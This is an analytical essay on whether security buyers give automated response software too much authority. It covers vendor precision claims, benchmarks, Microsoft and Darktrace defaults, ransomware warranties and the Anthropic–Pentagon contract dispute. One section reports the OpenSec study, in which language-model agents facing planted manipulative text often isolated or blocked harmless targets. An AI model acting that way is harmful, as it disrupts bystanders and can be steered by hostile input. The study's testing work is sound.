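Microsoft calculates precision from live customer data. It classifies each detection as a true or false positive using machine learning, evidence from its other products and expert review. Microsoft is therefore evaluating its own detector, partly with the same kinds of evidence that triggered the detection. If an approved data migration looks enough like ransomware that both the detector and the later check misclassify it, Microsoft will count the isolation as correct. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*,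 a technology blog's review of the feature, points out that 99% is a threshold for the detector's output, not an error rate for the whole process. The blog also notes that, as a safeguard, Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done without doing it.

An average over all customers can hide large differences between them. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 isolations happen at ordinary offices, where precision is 99.9%, and the other 1,000 happen at companies whose engineers run unusual administrative scripts, where precision is 91%. That makes 9 mistaken isolations at the offices and 90 at the other companies. Overall precision is still 99%, but a buyer in the second group should expect mistakes at nine times the overall rate.

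A vendor can also raise precision by having the software act only in the clearest cases and leave the rest to people. Security Point Break (2026) reports that another Microsoft tool, an AI agent that looks for threats in Defender, had a live precision of 72.9% for signs of a break-in, where 32 of 118 detections were false, and about 81% for later stages of an attack. These figures don't contradict the 99%, because the agent has a different job. But a company that let software isolate a machine whenever this agent raised an alert would isolate one by mistake roughly one time in four or five. The 99% is evidence for letting the software act alone on the verdicts Microsoft measured, but not on anything else the product can detect.

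### Systems that find the threat and hit bystanders too

The difference between detection and action is especially clear with language models. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four of them in charge of simulated incidents. Each model could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker advanced through the network. The attacker had planted text in the evidence to manipulate the model.

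| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with at least one mistaken action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% |

Whenever the four models acted, they identified the real threat, so all four would have scored well on a test that measured only detection. But they also took a little over four mistaken actions against harmless targets for every ten correct actions. In most cases, a model had not looked up trusted evidence about a target before acting on it.

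Each model faced only 40 incidents, and newer models have replaced all four, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for current products. Commercial systems also add rules and limits that the simulation lacked. Buyers probably still have to test a system's actions separately from its verdicts.

Benchmarks often don't. *SIR-Bench* (2026) scores AI agents on how well they sort real attacks from false alarms, and it weights missed attacks more heavily because a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". That is reasonable for an agent that only gives advice. With detection rate $R$ and the share of false alarms correctly dismissed $J$, the usual formula for this weighting is

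$$F_3 = \frac{10RJ}{9J + R}$$

Experienced analysts, who catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, score about 0.86. An agent that catches 99% of attacks but dismisses only half of the false alarms would score higher, at 0.90. If it had authority to isolate machines, it would act on the other half of the false alarms.

### What a buyer can check before signing

The obvious way for a buyer to check a vendor's claims is to run the product in audit mode on its own network for a month or two and have its staff judge each action the product would have taken.

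A trial can expose a bad product fairly quickly, but confirming a good one takes far longer. If a product's true precision were 99%, the chance of three or more mistakes in 20 isolations would be about one in a thousand, so a buyer who sees three should reject the claim of 99% precision. Twenty correct isolations in a row are weaker evidence, because a product with only 90% precision has a 12% chance of achieving that. To be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%, a buyer would need to see 299 isolations without a mistake, which would take about 15 years at 20 isolations a year.

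Kohgadai puts the median number of alerts at about 100 a day, so a buyer can learn within weeks how well a product sorts them. Rare, disruptive actions are the hardest to test, but they are also where the buyer most needs an error rate. The buyer can partly get around this by replaying past migrations and maintenance work during the trial to see whether the product would have isolated anything.

### What public tests measure

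Independent laboratories can run more cases than one buyer. The best-known test comes from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that imitates real attackers' methods against security products. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the 2025 round included a test of only harmless activity, in which any block counted as a false positive. Products from three of the 11 vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked some of that activity. MITRE dropped another test, in which attackers manipulated sign-in systems, because it was too hard to tell malicious changes from legitimate administration. Software with authority to disable accounts has to make the same distinction on a live network.

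MITRE does test for mistaken blocking, but one scenario is too few to estimate an error rate. TechSpective (2025) reports that CrowdStrike announced 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives from this round. That is a good result, but precision in daily use could still be well below 99%. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warns that vendors who advertise 100% may be showing selected results or using settings too aggressive for a real company.

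Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in MITRE's evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) described Microsoft's decision as particularly surprising because the company had used its earlier ranking in its marketing. The companies said the test took too many resources. Their absence left buyers with one less way to compare three major suppliers.

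AV-Comparatives (2025), an Austrian testing laboratory, ran 50 attack scenarios against each of 12 products and estimated what each product would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years. The estimate includes the cost of blocking or reporting harmless activity. Bitdefender, whose product did well, says the testers check for these errors by opening clean files, visiting clean websites and using administrative tools for legitimate work.

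Five of the 12 products incurred such costs, which changed the ranking considerably. ESET and CrowdStrike both stopped and reported all 50 attacks. ESET scored slightly higher for doing so early (98.0% against 97.7%) and had a lower list price (\$152 per computer against \$475). Yet its estimated total cost was \$2,132, compared with \$1,245 for CrowdStrike. About \$1,320 of ESET's total, inferred from the published totals, comes from its "moderate" rate of mistakes. The cost of mistakes is based on a 2015 estimate of what inaccurate alerts cost companies, adjusted for inflation, so the amounts are rough.

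Microsoft Defender is not among the ten products AV-Comparatives names, but another laboratory, SecureIQLab (2024), tested it and gave it 100% for resistance to false positives but only 81.25% for the accuracy of its attack investigations. All three laboratories look at harmless activity in some form, but they mostly measure whether a product blocks a file or program it should have allowed. A buyer can't learn from these results how often the product would isolate a healthy server or lock out an innocent administrator.

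### How buyers check in practice

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Among practitioners, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The common complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident but wrong answers. About two thirds said AI had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times.

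The increase may reflect heavier use rather than worse products. More teams now use them for serious work, and a SANS instructor quoted alongside the results thinks this has revealed more of their flaws. The questions also combine detection with response, so the 63% doesn't measure how often software isolates the wrong device or account.

When asked how they judge whether AI works, 45% of teams said they track savings in time and cost, and 37% said they track precision. Only 25% track the share of real threats the AI catches, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate. Bromiley also found that 69% of organisations assess their suppliers' AI risks, but 47% of these trust vendors to manage that risk without an audit, up from 27% in 2025.

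Prophet Security's survey is more reassuring about validation. Kohgadai reports that 57% of teams have a person review every AI verdict before closing an alert, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 32% test the AI on labelled data or simulated attacks. Another 19% rely on accuracy figures from the vendor, and 5% have no formal process. Teams could choose more than one answer, so some of the 19% probably also do their own checks. Only 30% of AI users said the AI agrees with an experienced analyst at least 90% of the time.

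Both surveys have commercial interests behind them. Backslash Security, a software security vendor, sponsored the SANS survey and benefits if companies worry about the risks of AI. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations centres. Kohgadai is Prophet's director of product marketing, and his advice to widen the AI's autonomy as its measured accuracy improves would help Prophet's sales. The Prophet sample is also small. Only 100 of its 250 respondents (40%) already run AI, so if only they answered the validation questions, the 19% is about 19 teams.

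Buyers can check much of what vendors claim, and many do. Analysts can compare the system's routine verdicts with their own, so the premise that buyers cannot know how often it errs is too strong for those verdicts. The premise holds much better for containment, where cases are rare and few teams keep count.

### Does bad information drive out good products?

*The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, uses second-hand cars to illustrate what can happen when sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then pushes the price down further.

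Suppose a carefully tested security product is worth \$100,000 to a buyer and costs \$60,000 to supply, while a carelessly tested one is worth \$40,000 and costs \$20,000. If three quarters of the products on sale are careless, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most \$55,000, the average value. The careful vendor can't cover its costs at that price, so it either leaves the market or tests less carefully.

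Trials and references limit this. A careful vendor can offer a long trial in audit mode, which a careless one would avoid, and can put the buyer in touch with existing customers. Subscriptions also help, since a disappointed customer can leave. Gartner's *Sangfor A3 SecOps*, which contains the firm's advice on buying AI agents for security teams, recommends one-year terms and clear measures of success partly for this reason. These remedies work best for faults that show up quickly, and mistaken containment may not show up within the first year. Vendors also choose which references to offer. Security Point Break notes that virtually none of Microsoft's rivals has published comparable data on the precision of its AI agents in live use, although a vendor with excellent figures would seem to have good reason to publish them.

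Over-delegation becomes a risk when security buyers believe the 99% claim, or when their executives believe it and overrule the analysts who don't. Akerlof's argument doesn't by itself imply over-delegation, because his buyers know they lack information and protect themselves by paying less.

### The word "autonomous"

Vendors also describe their products as more independent than they are. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examines XBOW, a system that searches software for security flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches proposes an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, and places today's most advanced tools at levels 3 and 4. He warns that buyers who take the label literally may reduce oversight when they most need it.

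He offers no evidence that buyers have done this, and he works for a company that develops a competing system. XBOW tests software by attacking it, so it has no authority over a customer's defences. Still, the warning fits the premise about checking, because a buyer who hears that a product already works without people may not ask how many people were checking it when the vendor measured its accuracy.

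Industry analysts have disputed the idea of a security team without people. Gartner published a research note called *Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. According to a summary from Riedel Networks, a network provider, Gartner advises security leaders to use AI to support staff, not to replace them completely. Forrester's *The "Autonomous SOC" Is A Pipe Dream* argues that attackers break rules while software stays within the constraints people set for it, and that technology lacks human ingenuity. The claim about ingenuity no longer holds up well, since Barnes cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote more than 40 working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, for about \$30 to \$50 of computing.

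These predictions matter less to the question of authority than their titles suggest, because a fully staffed security operations centre can still let its software isolate any machine without human approval. In a statement on the future of security products, Gartner itself said that organisations will need defences that act "preemptively and independently of humans". Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, addresses the buyer's decision more directly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he lists autonomous response to intrusions among the tasks he considers "plausible but risky".

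### When regulators punish false claims

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers a combined \$400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by saying its drive-through voice system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed a person's help.

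The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, has brought cases closer to a security buyer's problem. In 2024 it accused Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, of overstating how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said testing showed the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

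These cases give vendors a reason to avoid plainly false numbers, but they came after customers had bought the products, and none concerned automatic containment. They also depended on evidence that contradicted the company's claims. Outsiders can test a text detector by running it on a set of documents and counting the errors, but they can't check a precision figure that a vendor calculates from its customers' private data.

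## How response products set authority through modes, defaults and warranties

The third premise of the over-delegation argument is that vendors make wide authority the default and reward customers who grant it. This premise is easier to check than the one about error rates, because vendors publish their settings and warranty terms. The settings and terms from Darktrace, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Sophos show how much authority customers start with and what they lose by granting less.

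### How Darktrace chooses a response

Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that watches a network and can block traffic on it. The software learns how each device normally behaves, including which machines it contacts and how, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks. When a device departs from this "pattern of life", the software raises an alert. It then blocks traffic in proportion to the threat, and broadens the block if the activity gets worse.

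Heinemeyer (2019), in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response*, follows a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer through these steps.

| What the infected devices did | What the software proposed |
|---|---|
| One device downloaded a program from a server that no other device had ever contacted | Block connections to that server's address and port |
| It contacted the same server again | Block all of the device's outgoing traffic |
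| After several quiet days, it sent a remote administration tool to 38 other machines and infected 28 of them | Restrict the device to its normal behaviour, then block all its outgoing connections 40 minutes later |
| At least 40 devices encrypted files | Quarantine those devices |

The first block would have barely affected the device's owner, since the device could still have reached every other address. Starting with a narrow block limits the harm from a mistake. One weakness of the method is that rare but legitimate work, such as a server's first data migration, also looks unusual.

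None of the proposed blocks took effect. The customer had set the software to wait for approval, and nobody gave it.

### From approval to autonomy

Darktrace's product brief describes two modes. In human confirmation mode, the software recommends an action and a person approves it, for example from a phone. In active mode, the software acts within its "defined operating parameters" without anyone logging in. Darktrace presents the first mode as a way to build trust in the second. A customer can also leave response passive, so the product only detects and reports.

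Human confirmation is the second rung on the ladder of authority, and active mode is the fourth or fifth, depending on whether the customer sets limits. According to Darktrace's *Disarming attacks anywhere and everywhere*, customers can restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or events. A company could therefore require approval during the day, when its engineers are at work, and let the software act alone at night.

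According to the same page, "many switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks" as they come to trust the software. The page doesn't give a number, or mention how many customers kept approval or went back to it. Even if the statement is accurate, a few weeks of use mostly tests the narrow blocks that the software proposes often. A customer might see no quarantine in that time, and then give the software authority to quarantine servers based on its record with single connections.

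Heinemeyer calls human confirmation "a starter mode", which suggests to buyers that they should eventually leave it. Darktrace therefore encourages wide authority, but the customers in its published cases began with human approval and had to choose to give it up. This is weaker than the premise that sellers make wide authority the default.

*Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (Nichols, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a customer's choice. Nichols was a security analyst at AAA Washington, a motoring organisation that also sells insurance and travel. In about 2020 his team realised it had no reliable way to contain an attack at 3 a.m. Many people recommended hiring an outside security operations centre. The team disliked the work of setting one up, and expected a technician watching hundreds of other networks not to understand theirs.

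Nichols's organisation tried Darktrace instead. In the first week, the software revealed to the team that a backup appliance was sending a gigabyte of data to a distant data centre every other night. Nichols describes the organisation as risk-averse, so it started the software in human confirmation mode. The software took about two weeks to learn the network. It never quarantined a device, and the team found its actions "extremely accurate, and minimally disruptive".

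Nichols doesn't state when AAA Washington moved to active mode, but he credits the product with closing the gap in round-the-clock response. It could hardly have done so if every overnight action had to wait for someone to approve it. This is probably a common path to autonomy. A company that buys a product because nobody works at night has little use for an approval mode at night, whatever the vendor recommends. The account appeared on Darktrace's own blog, so it describes a satisfied customer who may not be typical.

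### Attacks that approval failed to stop

Darktrace also publishes accounts of attacks that succeeded while its software waited for approval. *How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022) describes an intruder who logged in to a customer's device at midnight. At 6:36 a.m. the software proposed blocking the device's outgoing connections for an hour. Nobody approved the block, and at 6:59 the device downloaded malware that uses infected machines for flooding attacks. Staff quarantined the device at 8:54.

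Sosa concludes that autonomous mode would have "entirely prevented" the attack. The block would probably have stopped the 6:59 download. But it would have expired at 7:36, more than an hour before anyone intervened, and the intruder might still have been able to log in. Preventing the rest of the attack would have depended on the software detecting new activity and imposing another block.

Something similar happened to a healthcare organisation in January 2026. Its software was in autonomous mode and blocked the suspicious connections, but only temporarily. Darktrace reports that the attack continued once the blocks expired, and the attackers encrypted data. Short blocks are a sensible precaution because a mistaken one soon expires. But they only delay an attack, and a company without staff to respond in that time can still lose its files.

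In the attack that Heinemeyer describes, alerts continued for five days. A customer that answered approval requests within an hour would have contained the first download long before the encryption began. The case is good evidence against an approval step that nobody staffs, but much weaker evidence against requiring approval at all. Vendors also have little reason to publish cases in which the software blocked something a hospital needed and a person would have refused to approve the block. Buyers who learn about the two modes from case studies will therefore hear mostly about the harm caused by delay.

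### Microsoft's changing defaults

Microsoft made wide authority the default in stages, starting with a Defender feature called automated investigation and remediation. When an alert fires, the feature examines files, running programs and services on the machine and classifies each as malicious, suspicious or clean. For anything malicious, it prepares a remedy, such as quarantining a file or stopping a service. The customer's setting determines whether the remedy needs approval.

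| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | By default, every remedy still needs approval |
| 16 August 2020 | New customers start on full automation |
| 16 February 2021 | Existing customers who opted into preview features move to full automation |
| May 2023 | Attack disruption, a separate feature that contains devices and accounts, is on by default in public preview |
| September 2026 | Customers can no longer start an automated investigation by hand |

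Microsoft's July 2020 guide still listed approval for any remedy as the default. In January 2021, Microsoft employee israelcohen (2021) announced the next change in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. He wrote that the company had improved its malware detection and added a way to undo remedies, and that customers left on the old default had stayed at high risk while actions waited for approval.

These are good reasons when the action is quarantining a file, which is narrow and which a customer can undo on one machine or across the whole organisation. For most companies, requiring a person to approve each quarantine would probably be under-delegation.

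Customers on the preview programme had 30 days' notice of the change, and those who did nothing gave the software more authority. Microsoft left alone any levels that customers had already set for groups of devices, so its choice applied only where companies had never made their own. Smaller firms may have no choice, since Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that Defender for Business, the version for small companies, runs on full automation and offers no other level.

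Defaults can also leave authority too low. Customers who joined before August 2020 and never defined device groups kept a default that requires someone to approve remedies, which expire after seven days without approval. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) suggests that some of these companies may have spent years detecting malware and letting the remedies expire. Everywan sells security monitoring and acknowledges that it benefits from such worries. It doesn't say how many companies were affected, but the evidence for the approval default and the seven-day limit doesn't depend on Everywan's account.

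### What the 40% figure measures

israelcohen's main statistical argument for the change was that Defender removed 40% more malware for customers on full automation than for those on "lower levels", counting only samples it had identified with high confidence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, for several reasons.

The two groups of customers probably differed in other ways. Approval had been the default for years, so many companies on full automation had changed the setting themselves. These companies may also have installed Defender on more machines or connected more of its features. Others may have chosen full automation because they had more infections. Either way, they would have had more malware removed even if the setting made no difference. Microsoft doesn't say whether it adjusted the figure for the number of machines or infections.

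"Lower levels" can also include customers who turned automated investigation off altogether. The feature removes nothing for them, so including them would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to approval.

Part of the difference then comes from how the software handles unanswered requests. Suppose two identical companies each have 140 malicious files. At the first, the software removes all 140. At the second, staff approve 100 removals and let the other 40 requests lapse. The first company has 40% more removals, whether or not the lapsed requests did any harm. The approval step left the second company exposed if the 40 files stayed on working laptops, but the lapsed requests did no harm if staff had already wiped those laptops by hand.

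The figure also counts only the malware removed, not the legitimate files that the software removed by mistake or any work that stopped as a result. In the formula for a safe grant of authority, it therefore helps estimate the harm from waiting for approval, but not the harm from mistakes that approval would prevent.

Microsoft could have made a much better comparison, between companies that joined in the weeks before 16 August 2020 and those that joined in the weeks after. The two groups were probably similar but started on different defaults, so comparing their infections, outages and reversed actions over the following year would have come close to an experiment. Instead, Everywan found the 40% figure still in Microsoft's documentation in August 2026, and still attributed to data from "the past year", the same words used in the January 2021 announcement.

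### What customers can switch off

Attack disruption can do more than remove files. It isolated the workstation at QNET, and it can also disable user accounts. In an online question session, Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the feature was on by default and that its actions "do not have a pending state", meaning they never wait for approval.

Microsoft explains in its configuration guide that attack disruption can act without approval even on a group of devices set to a "Semi" level, which requires approval for some or all remedies, such as removing files. To exempt the group, a customer has to choose "no automated response", which also ends automated investigation and removal of malware on those devices.

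As a result, a company can require approval before Defender quarantines a single file, but not before it disables an administrator's account. The company can only let Defender disable that account without approval or rule that out in advance. Some buyers would have good reason to want an approval option for administrators' accounts, because delays and mistaken lockouts are both very damaging there.

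Buyers do keep some control. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists three kinds of exclusion:

- individual user accounts;
- groups of devices;
- single network addresses or ranges of them.

Staff can also undo every action, although this doesn't reverse the downtime a service has already had. Microsoft advises against any exclusions. A customer who wants to turn the whole feature off must open a support case with a brief explanation. The software then still sends alerts but takes no action.

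A company that has made up its mind can easily open a support case, so the default has more influence on companies that never consider the question or find the controls awkward. On Microsoft's forum, a customer posting as mtcsb wanted to disable all automated actions by Defender's identity product and found only a list for excluding users one at a time. Another user replied that the feature had seldom triggered, had been justified every time it did, and had an undo button. One user's experience of a rare event can't establish an error rate, but it does suggest that the feature seldom acts.

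In the most recent change, Microsoft told customers that it would withdraw the separate investigation feature in early September (*Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed*, 2026). The change does not grant the software more authority. Microsoft said that the antivirus software already detects and responds automatically, and that the change would "lift the onus of protection from customers". Staff who want to check a machine can run a full antivirus scan.

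This takes an option away from people without obviously permitting the software to do anything new. Everywan argues that the replacement is weaker. A scan looks for bad files on one machine, whereas an automated investigation could follow a suspicious file to other machines and prepare remedies there. Automated investigations also had a useful limit, since they needed approval before spreading to ten or more devices. Microsoft's notice doesn't mention whether that limit survives. Any prepared response that relied on starting an investigation stopped working.

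Microsoft's settings therefore support the premise's claim about defaults, but they don't establish that the defaults are unsafe. Full automation is probably right for most customers when the action is removing files. Whether it is right for disabling accounts depends on the customer, and the product makes it hard to reduce that authority without removing it entirely.

### What the warranties require

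Some vendors promise to pay if ransomware gets past their product, but only if the customer lets the product act. SentinelOne, which makes endpoint protection software, offers one such warranty and last revised its terms in May 2026. Sophos offers another for its managed service, in which its analysts watch the customer's machines.

| Term | SentinelOne | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| Authority the customer must grant | "Protect" for both malicious and suspicious threats | "Authorize" or "Collaborate with authorize" |
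| Loss covered | Actual damages from a successful ransomware attack | Listed expenses after ransomware causes irretrievable loss of data |
| Limit per affected device | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| Limit per year | \$1 million | \$1 million, with at most \$100,000 per claim for a ransom |
| Payment for a mistaken action | None | None |

"Protect" means that the software acts on a threat instead of only reporting it. SentinelOne requires this setting for suspicious threats as well as malicious ones, although a suspicious verdict is by definition less certain. As the earlier worked example showed, when verdicts are less precise, human approval is worthwhile even to prevent much less harmful mistakes. A customer might therefore want the software to act alone on malicious verdicts but wait for approval on suspicious ones, at least on important servers, but the warranty doesn't allow this. Its configuration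 clause refers to "all Endpoints of the Company", so on a literal reading, a customer who chooses a lower setting for one sensitive server could lose cover for every machine.

The warranty also requires customers to keep nearly all detection engines on and forbids exclusions that SentinelOne advises against. If the software detects ransomware without blocking it, the customer must clean up and restore the files within an hour of "infection/discovery". A company that discovers an overnight infection in the morning may already have missed that deadline. SentinelOne waives the requirement for customers who also buy its own monitoring service, so the warranty rewards buying more from the vendor as well as granting the software more authority.

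Sophos' *Breach Protection Warranty for MDR Complete* is less strict about authority. Cover ends if the customer chooses "Notify only", under which Sophos reports threats and leaves the response to the customer, or "Collaborate", under which Sophos needs the customer's consent to act. But the warranty allows "Collaborate with authorize", under which Sophos tries to reach the customer first and acts if nobody answers. This is a sensible compromise because it lets the customer's engineers stop a mistake if they are available, and limits the delay when they are asleep to the time Sophos spends trying to contact them.

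The Sophos terms are also weaker evidence about software than they appear, because the customer authorises an outside firm whose analysts may decide on each action themselves. In that case a person still makes each decision, even though the customer no longer approves it.

Neither warranty pays for a mistaken action. SentinelOne defines a breach as unauthorised access in the form of ransomware, and Sophos requires a confirmed ransomware attack. If the software isolates a healthy server, there has been no ransomware, so the customer has no claim. Sophos also excludes failures of its own infrastructure and software failures that affect customers on a large scale, and it disclaims liability for business interruption. A customer could still try to recover its losses under the main contract.

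### How much the warranties are worth

Warranty payments alone are too small and too conditional to justify giving a response system much extra authority. Suppose a company has 300 computers and a 1% chance each year of a ransomware attack that hits all of them and meets every condition. The most it could receive is \$300,000, so the warranty is worth at most \$3,000 a year. Mistakenly isolating a busy server once could easily cost more than that.

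The real chance of payment may be much lower. Sophos pays nothing for attacks in a subscription's first 60 days, or for attacks through a critical flaw that the customer had left unpatched for more than seven days. It also requires customers to back up their data routinely, but pays only if the data is irretrievable, which excludes cases where the customer can restore most of it from a backup. A customer that follows the rules will therefore seldom have a claim unless the attackers also destroy its backups. SentinelOne requires every covered machine to be fully patched and excludes breaches caused mainly by the customer's negligence.

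A warranty can still influence a purchase beyond its cash value. An executive defending the choice of product can tell the board that the vendor stands behind it, and a manager who wants to require approval may have to explain why the company should give up a \$1 million guarantee. The two warranty documents alone don't show how often this happens or whether any customer has changed a setting to keep its cover.

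Vendors have a strong reply to the complaint that these terms reward wide authority. A company can't sensibly guarantee the results of a product that the customer has barred from acting, so on this view the condition limits the vendor's promise to what the vendor controls. In the attack Heinemeyer describes, the software detected the threat at the start, and the customer let the attack run for five days. If Darktrace had guaranteed against that loss, it would have paid for the customer's inaction, and customers with such a guarantee would have less reason to answer alerts.

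The reply justifies requiring some authority to act, but it doesn't explain why SentinelOne needs that authority for suspicious threats on every machine when Sophos can offer a similar guarantee to customers who want to be asked first. It also doesn't explain why both vendors pay only for successful attacks, when a mistaken isolation is at least as much under the vendor's control.

Covering mistakes on ordinary computers might be cheap. If a product isolates 20 devices a year for one customer at 99% precision, it makes one mistake every five years on average. With the same limit of \$1,000 per device, the vendor would expect to pay at most \$200 a year. Servers are harder to cover because the losses are larger and the vendor and customer may disagree about whether the action was mistaken. If the vendor paid for the consequences, a customer could also be careless about telling the software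 of planned work. Those are reasons to set a low limit and exclude some cases, as both vendors already do for ransomware. Currently, a customer who grants more authority gains protection against missed attacks but bears the full cost of mistakes.

### Terms that buyers write

Buyers can also increase a response system's authority through their contracts, even if those contracts never mention approval. Suppose a company hires a managed detection and response firm and requires it to contain any attack within ten minutes. In Prophet Security's survey, the median analyst took 23 minutes just to open an alert. To meet the deadline reliably, the provider would probably need the company's advance consent, and perhaps software that acts without the provider's analysts. If the contract penalises late containment but not mistaken containment, the provider also has a financial reason to act on weak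 evidence.

A buyer could correct this by counting mistaken actions as well as minutes, or by applying the deadline only to narrow actions such as isolating a laptop. Advance consent can also remain optional. Sophos customers may choose "Notify only" and keep the service, but they lose the warranty.

### When the buyer pressed and the seller resisted

In the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, the buyer pushed for wider authority. Anthropic's contracts prohibited two uses of Claude, one of them in fully autonomous weapons. In January, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the language.

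Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involvement. He did not oppose them in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

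The Pentagon's position was about who should set the limits on its use of the technology. *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. If that was true, the department was asking for permission it did not plan to use. The contract would have removed the seller's limit, leaving the law and the department's own rules to determine how much authority the system could have. Those rules might have been strict, so the demand alone doesn't prove that the Pentagon would have delegated too much.

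A customer has reason to worry about a vendor's control over a product after the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Pentagon memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. Microsoft's customers depend on their supplier in a similar way, but Microsoft used its control to widen its software's authority by default.

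In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one in September. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the law did not require the company to have a bad motive. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Another court had already set aside a separate designation made under a different law.

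The dispute complicates the premise that sellers push for their products to have more authority. Anthropic gave up business to keep a limit on what its product could do, and the buyer punished it. If Henderson is right about the effect on other suppliers, a powerful buyer can also discourage sellers from offering such limits. But few buyers can exclude a supplier from an entire market, and most of the harm from a mistaken weapon strike is irreversible and falls on people outside the contract. A company choosing whether its security software may isolate a server lacks that power over its vendor, and the vendor has a less clear reason to refuse.

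The case is still open. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's request in October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued in November that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

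## Staff savings and the cost of human approval

If an isolation needs human approval at 3 a.m., someone must be awake to give it, and the company pays for that person's whole shift even if no request arrives. The fourth premise of the over-delegation argument is that companies will want to save this money and that, once they have let staff go, they can't easily bring human approval back.

### What one post costs

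A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training raise that to 4.9 people if each works 1,800 hours a year.

Crowley (2025) found in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that a fully staffed security operations centre most commonly has two to ten people, and he suggests planning for ten. One round-the-clock post would take up about half of a ten-person team, and a team of four couldn't fill it. Yet 79% of the centres run day and night. Crowley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that companies often have an outside firm do the monitoring after hours. His respondents work in security operations, so the surveys barely cover companies without such a team. The share of all companies with someone on duty at night is probably much lower than 79%.

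If an analyst costs \$100,000 a year, the post costs about \$500,000. If the software makes 20 containment requests a year and the post exists only to answer them, each approval costs \$25,000 instead of the \$50 assumed for $w$ earlier. With the other figures unchanged, the company should let the system act alone if a mistaken action costs less than \$8.96 million at a precision of 0.99, up from \$3.97 million. At a precision of 0.80, the limit rises from \$160,500 to \$410,000. A company that grants more authority because it can't afford a night post may therefore be making the right choice.

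The cost per approval falls sharply if the approver has other work. An analyst who spends the night investigating alerts can answer a request in a few minutes. An outside firm can share one post among 25 such customers, which cuts the cost to \$1,000 per approval. An engineer on call at home may be cheaper still but will usually take longer to answer.

### Budgets for software and for people

Security managers often find it easier to get money for software than for staff. In a 2026 survey, Crowley asked 69 senior security executives what most limited their ability to fund their priorities. They mainly named staffing problems, including headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff. Crowley concludes that technology budgets "move faster than headcount approvals". A manager who can't get five new posts may still be able to buy a product that acts on its own.

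Three quarters of the executives said their management understands that technology works only when skilled people run it. But SANS Institute (2026) reports that only 32% of practitioners think management pays close attention to hiring and keeping security staff, compared with 59% of executives. Executives make the hiring decisions, so they may not see how understaffed their teams are. In the 2025 survey, a SANS instructor worried that leaders would treat AI as a shortcut to fill staffing gaps. SANS sells training for security staff, so it has an interest in employers valuing them.

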